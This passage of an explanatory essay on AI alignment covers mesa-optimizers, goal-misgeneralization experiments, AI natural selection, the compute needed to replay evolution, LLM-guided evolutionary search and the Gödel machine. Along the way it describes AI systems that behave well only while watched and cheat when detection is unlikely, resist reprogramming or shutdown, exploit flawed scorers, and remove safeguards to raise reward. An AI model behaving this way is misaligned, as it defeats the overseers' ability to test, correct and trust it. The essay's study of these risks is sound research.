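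They also explain why selection might favor these substitutes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain would avoid the injury without that reasoning. Early humans also couldn't discover DNA through their senses, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of genetics. A desire for food requires far less inborn knowledge, because people can see and smell food.

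Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a general intelligence that wants other things. It is the only such case, so it can't show how likely this is, and nobody was supervising the process or testing people for the desired goal. Hubinger and colleagues say they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny".

The substitutes have not failed completely. There are more humans than ever, so by the crude standard of population, pursuing food and company has served reproduction well. But people are losing interest in large families now that they can choose, and natural selection could not have adapted human desires to contraceptives before they existed. A designer who relied on the correlation between sex and children would have seen nothing wrong for hundreds of thousands of years.

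### A formal version

Hubinger and colleagues turned the argument into a theory that covers any search for programs, including both evolution and the training of neural networks. The search is the base optimizer, and its scoring rule is the base objective. Sometimes the search may find a program that itself searches through possible plans and picks those that do best by some internal standard. They call such a program a mesa-optimizer, and its standard the mesa-objective. With θ for the program's parameters and π_θ for the way it behaves, the two levels are

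θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first argument, the search selects the parameters whose behavior scores best on the base objective, here the fitness score. But the program chooses its behavior using its own objective, the mesa-objective, which the search never scores. The two objectives must lead to similar behavior in training, but they can lead to completely different behavior elsewhere.

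This divides the problem of building a safe AI in two. Outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the designers want, and Sims's falling creatures were a failure of this kind. Inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system "pseudo-aligned" if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general. For example, a cleaning robot might want to sweep dusty floors rather than to have clean ones. It would do well in training, but given the chance it would scatter the dust again so that it could keep sweeping. Another robot might want dust in its vacuum cleaner, and would clean the floor until it noticed the soil in a potted plant and vacuumed that up instead.

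Not every program has a mesa-objective. A plant follows growth rules that evolution worked out in advance, and many neural networks may be similar bundles of rules. To see when a search would favor a program that does its own searching, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the base optimizer has P bits to spend on an environment with N different kinds of situation, each needing its own behavior. Building a program that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer divides what is left among the N situations, whereas the program can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. The optimization available in each situation is then

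(P − f(x))/N + x

An extra bit of internal search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits to build. Suppose the budget P is 10,000 bits and building x bits of search takes f(x) = x² bits. With N = 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, and the program's own search supplies only 0.5 percent of the optimization in each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50 and the share is 40 percent. With 200, the best x is 100, which uses the whole budget, and the program's own search supplies all of the optimization.

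The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the model leaves open whether a real search could find such a program. It does suggest that the danger is greatest for an AGI, which by definition must handle widely varied situations. When a genetic algorithm designs an antenna, plans of its own would do little to improve a candidate.

### Experiments on learned goals

The 2019 paper contained no experiments, but experiments soon followed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to earn more reward. They looked for agents that remained capable in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal there. An agent meets their definition if its reward is low and its behavior looks more like the pursuit of some other reward than like the output of an unoptimized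 program. The definition does not require any internal search.

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. In a second game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. In a third, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which needed keys that were scarce in training. Given plenty of keys, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

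Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a different learning method also led an agent to the coin, though that agent continued to learn in the altered levels, without information about rewards there. These results count against the idea that wrong goals are inevitable. But in each case the researchers already knew which two features they had to separate, and designers of an AGI may not know this.

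By 2026 researchers were trying to predict which goals would emerge. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Twelve agents learned a single target. The other 96 learned one target and then a second, with 3 million training steps for each. The researchers then tested every agent in 276 new environments, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts.

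The agents chose fairly consistently between the objects in these pairs, even though the training had not specified what they should do with them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. After training on the second target, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first, even when the second lacked those features. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new one.

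This is some of the best evidence that training can give an agent stable preferences that nobody chose. It is also encouraging, because the preferences followed patterns, and a simple model predicts them from an agent's training history. But the agents were small image-processing networks in toy mazes. They also tended to generalize by shape more than by color, whereas the agent in the earlier experiment chose the yellow gem for its color. A rule that works for one network and task may therefore fail for another.

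Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a failure into a language model. They wrote answers from two characters to 375 multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly if the question is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on these answers, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labeled A. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labeled B. The pattern held in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

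The model still knew the answers, but training had selected a character that did well on the rewarded questions, and that character's other habits came with it. In another version, the questions were labelled by year. Training on 2025 questions improved performance on those but left the model underperforming on questions from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve performance on 2027 questions. Regular retraining would therefore not help if a model behaved differently in whatever situation came next. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their experiment shows that a model can succeed in training and fail on identical tasks elsewhere, but they put both characters in the model themselves.

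Less contrived failures occur in language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes research in which fine-tuning on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice, left a model broadly misaligned. This shows that training can change much more than its designers intended. The research is weaker evidence about goals than the maze experiments, because a model might behave badly in many settings without pursuing a particular goal.

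### How far does evolution resemble gradient descent?

These experiments used gradient descent or close relatives of it, not evolution. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters to improve it. People often use the human case to argue that gradient descent, too, will produce minds with the wrong goals.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that this analogy is poor. Evolution trained human minds only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning. Each person then acquires values over a lifetime of experience, and training a neural network is more like that lifetime than like evolution. People who use contraception today learned their values in a modern environment, not on the savanna, so it is no surprise that they value different things than ancestral humans did. Pope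 says people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it, which is how learning from reward ought to work. AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose the rewards and experiences throughout training.

Another difference, which Hubinger and colleagues point out, is that evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which specifies it indirectly, while deep learning sets the individual parameters. This favors compact designs more strongly in evolution, which may in turn favor minds that do their own searching. A language model also learns from a vast amount of text about what people value, whereas early humans knew nothing about genes.

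Pope's argument is a good reason not to predict what gradient descent will do from humans' use of contraception, but it is a much weaker defense of using evolutionary search to build an AGI. Someone who mutates designs for learning machines and keeps the best performers is doing roughly what evolution did to brains, with an outer process that selects the learner and an inner one that forms its values. The human case is therefore still a fairly close precedent for the method Yudkowsky actually warned about, except that people would choose the tests.

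A second objection concerns arguments that count possible goals. Hubinger and colleagues reason that if training data cannot distinguish among many objectives, there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than to have the right objective, so most mesa-optimizers that do well will be pseudo-aligned. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this reasoning to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because so few of the possible sequences work. Working proteins resemble each other, and evolution modifies existing ones rather than drawing sequences at random. Developers likewise start from existing systems rather than drawing at random from all possible minds. They train these systems on data that people produced, and can study each result before taking the next step.

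The objection succeeds against any argument that derives a probability only from counting possibilities. The great majority of functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new ones, yet neural networks often do well on new examples because training favors some functions over others. For the same reason, training won't necessarily produce the goal the designers intended. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, apparently because that was easier to learn than finding coins. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster, but objects to treating disaster as the inevitable result of a large number of possibilities.

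So the central part of the argument does carry over to gradient descent. Both methods improve behavior on a score, several goals may earn the same score, and the simplest of them may not be the one people want. Features peculiar to evolution, such as the bottleneck of DNA and the random loss of equally fit candidates, do not carry over. In an evolving population, selection leaves the ratio between two equally good types unchanged, apart from chance. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that a simplified form of gradient training behaves differently. If w_1 and w_2 are the weights of two behaviors that both earn the maximum reward r*, and J is the current average reward, then the gap between the parameters that control their weights grows at the rate

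(w_1 − w_2)(r* − J)

Whichever behavior starts with more weight extends its lead as long as the average reward is below the maximum. The developers' choice of starting point may therefore determine which of two equally rewarded goals prevails. If they know what the starting point contains, this would give them more influence than they have over random drift.

### Could people breed for kindness?

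If selection can produce unwanted goals, perhaps people could use it to produce good ones. One proposal is to put many AIs in a simulated world where they compete for resources and only those that cooperate succeed. The winners are allowed to improve themselves and move on to the next world. After enough generations, the survivors should value other minds and keep that value as they modify themselves.

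The fitness function would need a measure of cooperation, which could go wrong in the same way as Sims's measure of walking. If it counted helpful acts, two AIs could raise their scores by passing the same resource back and forth. Even a perfect measure would not solve the problem of the two agents in the maze. If cooperation is always the best way to win, an AI that cares about others and one that only wants to win will both cooperate.

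Suppose an AI gains 1 point by cheating a partner but loses 20 if the simulation catches it. A calculating AI will cheat whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 5 percent. If the chance is never below 10 percent in the simulation, it won't cheat there, and it will score as well as a kind AI. If the chance is 1 percent somewhere it is used later, it will cheat. The designers could add situations in which cheating looks safe and then punish it anyway, but this would favor suspicious AIs as well as kind ones. If they include situations in which cheating really does raise the score, selection will favor the AIs that cheat.

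The proposal might still work, because selection might favor real kindness if it is simpler than constant calculation. A plain disposition to help saves an AI from estimating its chances every time, just as disliking pain saves a child from reasoning about its descendants. Even then, the AIs would have evolved to be kind to other AIs in the simulation, and they would not necessarily be kind to humans. If they protect their goals as Omohundro expects, they would preserve their disposition, whichever it was, when they rewrote themselves.

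Selective breeding is better evidence that people can shape what animals want. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, most of which are friendly to people and many of which are eager to please. They did it by keeping the animals whose behavior they liked, without any theory of canine psychology. But some dogs still bite, and breeders had advantages that people selecting an AGI would lack. Dogs live in much the same conditions in which people select them. They are also less intelligent than their breeders, so a dog is unlikely to work out that it should behave well only until it has had puppies.

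Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the disputed argument in 2023 that AIs across the industry will undergo natural selection even if nobody runs an evolutionary algorithm. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet these conditions because competing companies will have many different AIs, keep and copy the successful ones, and drop the rest. Since natural selection usually favors selfishness, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, he expects the most successful AIs to be selfish. He means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of humans, whether or not they have selfish feelings.

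In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions and still be much less Darwinian than evolution in the wild. In standard cases of natural selection, organisms inherit from one or two parents and change by small, undirected steps. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference. People can select AIs for docility and obedience, as they did with domestic animals, and fierce competition among AIs need not produce aggressive ones if customers prefer them tame.

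This convincingly answers the claim that selection as such favors selfishness, because it matters who or what does the selecting. But companies may not always select for docility. An AI that bends the rules without getting caught might make more money than one that never bends them, and buyers might not know the difference. Even careful breeders can select only for the docility they observe, and Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test while replicating faster outside it. Neither side has experiments that show which traits a real market in advanced AIs would favor.

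Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If superintelligent AIs "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision, selection would favor those best at surviving and eliminating competitors, and such AIs would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. Domestication therefore protects people only while they control which AIs get copied.

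## Could evolutionary search produce general intelligence at all?

Yudkowsky's warning matters only if evolutionary search can produce general intelligence. The main reason to think it can is that biological evolution already did so once. Mutation and selection turned simple animals into people, and the process required no understanding of intelligence. A computer that repeated enough of this process should get a similar result.

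Yudkowsky accepted this in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", an essay from December 2008 that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of his arguments with the economist Robin Hanson. The essay attacks five plans for building an AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
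- enter a huge number of common-sense facts
- copy a scanned brain part by part
- evolve an AI with enormous computing power

He wrote that the last two "will eventually work" with enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets.

Yudkowsky still thought people should not rely on brute-force methods, partly because nobody could predict what the resulting AI would do. He also thought that hoping for brute force kept people from studying intelligence, which would make the problem much easier, as chemistry did for the alchemists' problems. Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that the history of AI did not suggest powerful insights come often. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them soon. Their dispute also affects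 estimates of how much computation it would take to evolve an AI. A search may be able to skip most of what natural selection did if intelligence depends on a few good ideas, but there may be no shortcut if it depends on millions of details.

Developers have since built very capable AIs by training large neural networks without a theory of intelligence. This resembles the first plan on Yudkowsky's list, which he plainly doubted but did not rule out. The developers' success counts against his view that builders need deep insight, and it makes his warning about methods that work without such insight more pressing.

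### The price of a replay

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from human evolution. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The second is that genetic algorithms on fast enough computers could repeat what evolution did. The second argument needs an estimate of how fast the computers must be.

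Their estimate leaves out most of the history of life, since engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. It starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. It counts neurons rather than animals because scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search, and here that probably means simulating how their brains develop and learn.

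- **Neurons:** About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10^25.
- **Operations:** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one operation per neuron.
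- **Speed-up:** To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must run 10^9 times faster than life.

Multiplying these gives the required speed:

10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

The neuron model that needs the least computation lowers this to 10^34, and the most detailed one raises it to about 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their own factors imply. Bostrom repeated the range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

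These figures are speeds, but AI developers usually describe a training run by its total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year of computation at these speeds would total between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, directly estimated the total computation that evolution performed. This was one of six points of comparison she used to predict when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an enormous effect on the world. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. This is close to the lowest version of the earlier estimate, which was based on the number of insect neurons. Both assume that all the brains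 alive at one time perform about 10^25 operations per second.

| | Operations per second, over one year | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's factors, cheapest neurons | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's factors, most detailed neurons | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed | 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |

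xAI's Grok 4 (2025) had one of the largest training runs with a published estimate, at around 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger, so it makes little difference if more recent runs are ten times the size of Grok 4's. Waiting for faster chips would not help soon either. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, it would take about 120 years before a supercomputer could complete the least demanding replay in a year, and about 190 years for the most detailed.

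### How much could engineers save?

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it was not directed toward that goal. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those that help immune systems and parasites compete with each other. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Bigger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. An engineer could avoid these problems and give candidates a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

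Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and found no good basis for choosing. On the lowest estimate of the computation needed to replay evolution, saving five orders of magnitude would still leave about six billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Saving ten would leave about 60,000 times as much as Grok 4 used, and saving fifteen would leave roughly an equal amount. Saving twenty-five would let a single H100 chip evolve human intelligence in half a minute, so savings that large are believable only if the computation needed is actually near the top of the range. For a run lasting a year, Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of 10^25 operations per second assumes that a designer can save nine orders of magnitude even on the lowest estimate.

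The estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment for the brains to perceive and respond to. Natural evolution took place in a real environment, so it didn't need this computation. If Cotra's estimate for the brains were doubled to include an environment, each ten-meter square of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^12 operations per second, several times what a computer needs to run the video game *Minecraft*. Simulating the environment down to its molecules would take far too much computation to be feasible.

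Shulman and Bostrom suggested that an abstract world that rewards reasoning might evolve intelligence more effectively, and with less computation, than a close imitation of nature. This is plausible, but a designer would have to know which abstract tasks lead to general intelligence and which lead only to skill at those tasks, and blind evolution was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

Children and language models can gain impressive abilities from a much smaller training run, but neither shows that a search starting from nothing would need little computation. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over thirty years, and the largest AI training runs have passed that total. But a child starts with a brain that evolution produced, and a language model learns from text that people with such brains wrote.

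### Did Earth get lucky?

The calculations so far assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Intelligence may evolve on nearly every planet with life, or on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, because people can observe only outcomes that allow observers to exist. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a reliable search would need to replay evolution about a million times.

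Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of a relevant kind. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also favor theories on which more observers exist, other things equal.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. With SSA alone, people who don't yet know their room number should consider heads and tails equally likely. Anyone who then learns they are in the first ten rooms should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be there after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails. With SIA, people should start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads,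 because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that they are in the first ten rooms cancels this and leaves even odds.

The coin example carries over to the two theories about planets. If SSA is applied only to intelligent beings that evolved, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet whichever theory is true, so human existence is no evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. SIA, however, multiplies the odds in favor of the easy theory by 10^1000. Even if the biological evidence made the hard theory a trillion trillion times more likely, someone who accepts SIA would still be practically certain that the hard theory was false.

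The self-indication assumption (SIA) rules out the extreme rarity of intelligence that would make evolutionary search hopeless. It does not favor the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would appear as late as humans did, in a galaxy that looks empty. Many people will think that ruling out extreme rarity is too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no biology. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like them should be certain that it exists.

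### Clues from animals and timing

Those who reject the self-indication assumption (SIA) have to look at the details of evolution. The selection effect guarantees that human ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved these abilities, each on a separate branch. The path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably did not need extraordinary luck.

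In slides, Shulman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes three possibilities that remain open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very hard. Or the worm may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and humans would not be here to observe it otherwise. Eyes show how the last possibility might work. They evolved many times, but all of them rely on proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. It is also hard to learn much from human-level intelligence having appeared only once, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

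The timing of evolution is evidence too. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that these timescales suggest intelligence is rare. If it typically took much less time than a planet has, people should have appeared earlier. There is no reason to expect the typical time to match the lifetime of a star, so intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve on most planets, and it was luck that it appeared on Earth in time.

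The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t/T)^n

With 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, t/T is about 0.80.

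| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 1 in 3 billion |

Hanson calculated 21 percent for seven steps. A history with hundreds of hard steps would almost always finish much closer to the deadline, so evolution cannot have depended on constant good luck. Hard steps should also be far apart. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that very probably no more than one occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

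But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard they were. Hanson compared the steps to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that would normally take a million years takes no longer on average than one that would normally take ten hours. The timing is therefore consistent with one step that had a 1 in 10^1000 chance of happening. If that step came before neurons, an engineer could avoid it by starting the search with artificial neurons. If it came afterward, evolutionary search might fail no matter how much computing power it used. Shulman and Bostrom thought the evidence under SSA was mixed, but that it perhaps moderately supported the view that evolving intelligence is not extremely hard.

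### Mutations that are no longer blind

People who use evolutionary search today rarely start from nothing, and many have a language model propose the mutations. Suppose that improving a program requires ten specific characters in a specific place. Choosing each character at random from a hundred possibilities would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, even if the mutation always hit the right place. A language model trained on millions of programs might produce the right ten characters once in a thousand attempts, which reduces the number of attempts needed for that change by 17 orders of magnitude.

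*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single mutation could repair a short program containing up to five bugs. Random mutation succeeded exponentially less often as bugs were added, and never with five. The success rate of a language model trained on programmers' edits fell only when the fifth bug was added.

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, used such mutations to find new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023). It works as follows:

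1. People write a program that scores solutions, and a skeleton for the programs that will produce them. They leave one function for the search to improve, with a trivial version to start from.
2. The system picks two high-scoring versions from its database and puts them into a prompt, worst first.
3. A language model writes another version that continues the series.
4. The system runs it, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and scores the result.
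5. The new version goes into the database. The database holds several separate populations, and from time to time the system wipes out the worst half of these and restarts them from the best programs in the others.

One problem generalizes the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features. Mathematicians want the largest collection of cards that contains no such triple. With eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch also found better rules than standard ones for packing items into bins. It needed around a million proposals for a problem, so the language model was not simply reproducing a known answer.

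Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change whole files of code instead of one function. People mark the parts of a program that can change and supply a function that returns one or more scores. Two Gemini models then propose edits, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for quality. Candidates must pass easy tests before the system spends time on harder ones. AlphaEvolve usually needed thousands of proposals rather than millions.

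AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 percent and improved on it in about 20 percent. Its scheduling rule recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, and a faster piece of code cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Results were considerably worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and always asked for changes to the original program, which shows that selection contributed to the results.

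Such systems are hard to rank, because researchers usually test each on different problems. One of the most ambitious of 2026, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), evolves optimizers, which are programs that search for good solutions to other problems. One language-model agent rewrites the optimizer's code, and a second revises the instructions that both agents follow. Each new optimizer trains on a set of problems, and its score depends on how much of the gap between its starting solution and the best possible one it closes. If the quantity being minimized starts at 100, could fall to 0 and reaches 20, the optimizer scores 0.8. Yu and colleagues report that, after 100 rounds from a deliberately naive start, the system produced optimizers that beat the best human designs on three kinds of problem. These were standard synthetic test problems, and a good optimizer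 is still far from a general intelligence.

### The missing scorer

All three systems depend on an automatic scorer, which evolution never needed. Novikov and colleagues call this dependence AlphaEvolve's main limitation. The scorer should also reward partial progress. FunSearch can improve from 496 cards to 512 because a slightly larger collection gets a slightly higher score, but a test that only accepts or rejects a mathematical proof doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to correct.

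The scorer also has to be hard to cheat. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, such as a check that tested a condition only at selected points. Mathematicians can usually notice this and write a stricter check. Nobody has a comparable check for general intelligence, and even a perfect measure of ability would not reveal an evolved mind's goals.

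Slow feedback is another obstacle. In Cotra's formula, the computation needed to train a neural network is proportional to the length of experience needed to tell whether the network is doing better or worse. Her median estimates run from 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on that length, which she thought could be anything from a second to several years. Evolutionary search has the same problem. It can score thousands of sorting programs in a minute, but testing whether a candidate can run a company may take a simulated year.

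Without a scorer, developers could let candidates compete in a rich simulated world where survival is the only test. But they would then need computing power to simulate the world as well as the minds, and they would no longer choose what selection favors. In 2001, Yudkowsky could find no acceptable way to make this kind of undirected evolution safe.

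## Can a machine prove that each rewrite keeps its goals?

Evolutionary search needs a scorer because nobody works out in advance what a mutation will do. Friendly AI theorists preferred a system that works out the effects of changing itself and makes a change only after proving it acceptable. In an online discussion under the comment *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested this rule, and another replied that it was the obvious strategy and that MIRI's work had started from it. The reply added that some safe rewrites have no proof, but that Yudkowsky did not consider this a reason to reject the rule. The harder problem is that a system has trouble proving anything general about a successor that reasons the way it does.

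### The Gödel machine

A detailed design for such a system already existed on paper. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself. It works like this:

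1. Programmers give the machine a set of axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes its memory, what its initial program is, what the programmers know about its environment, and what it should maximize. Including the program's own description isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
2. One part of the program gets on with the task, using any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part, the proof searcher, runs short programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines, and observations of what the machine's memory contains.
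3. The searcher pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite.
4. It looks for a proof that ends in a "target theorem", which states that for some time t

   u(start the rewrite at t) > u(carry on with the current program at t)

   where u is the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
5. If it finds one before time t, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace all of its software.

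The value of keeping the present program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns one point every ten steps. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps to install and double its earnings, but would delete the proof searcher. Switching would earn 199,800 points, about twice what the machine would earn if it never changed. But suppose the axioms also imply that, if the searcher is kept, another 100,000 steps of searching will find a rewrite that earns a point every two steps. Ignoring the time needed to install that rewrite, waiting for it would earn 460,000 points, so the machine keeps its present program. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, the machine would switch, because switching would earn 469,500 points.

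Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that, if the axioms are consistent, starting the rewrite is better than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Consistency is also a weak condition, and the proofs are trustworthy only if the axioms are true. For example, an axiom that a battery lasts ten years can be consistent even if the battery lasts one, and a valid proof that relies on it may lead to a disastrous change.

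The search could also take far too long. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a probability that it assigns to each in advance, and a program with probability P may take about 1/P times as long to finish as it would alone. If the programming language has ten instructions, a fifty-instruction program might have a probability of 10^−50. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would then need over 10^24 years. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher to make it faster. To do so, however, the machine must first find a proof with the slow searcher.

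A machine that relies on proof will always miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues prove that no acceptance gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. They construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals faces the same problem. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, though he thinks the most general results of this kind matter little to a machine that deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. These results do not make proof unsafe, because a gate can still be reliable if it rejects some improvements. A gate that rejects everything, for example, never accepts a bad change.

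### Whatever goal it starts with

The Gödel machine does not check whether its utility function is a good one. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber calls it an "arbitrary user-defined utility function" and notes that rewrites can be optimal by its standard even if they destroy the proof searcher. The machine will likewise remove any other safeguard if it can prove that the safeguard lowers the expected reward.

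The machine could replace its utility function, since a rewrite can overwrite any of the software. But it would first have to prove that the replacement serves the old function better than keeping it would. Omohundro listed exceptional cases where this can happen, such as changing goals under duress. Apart from such cases, the design preserves the original function as long as the axioms are true and the hardware works.

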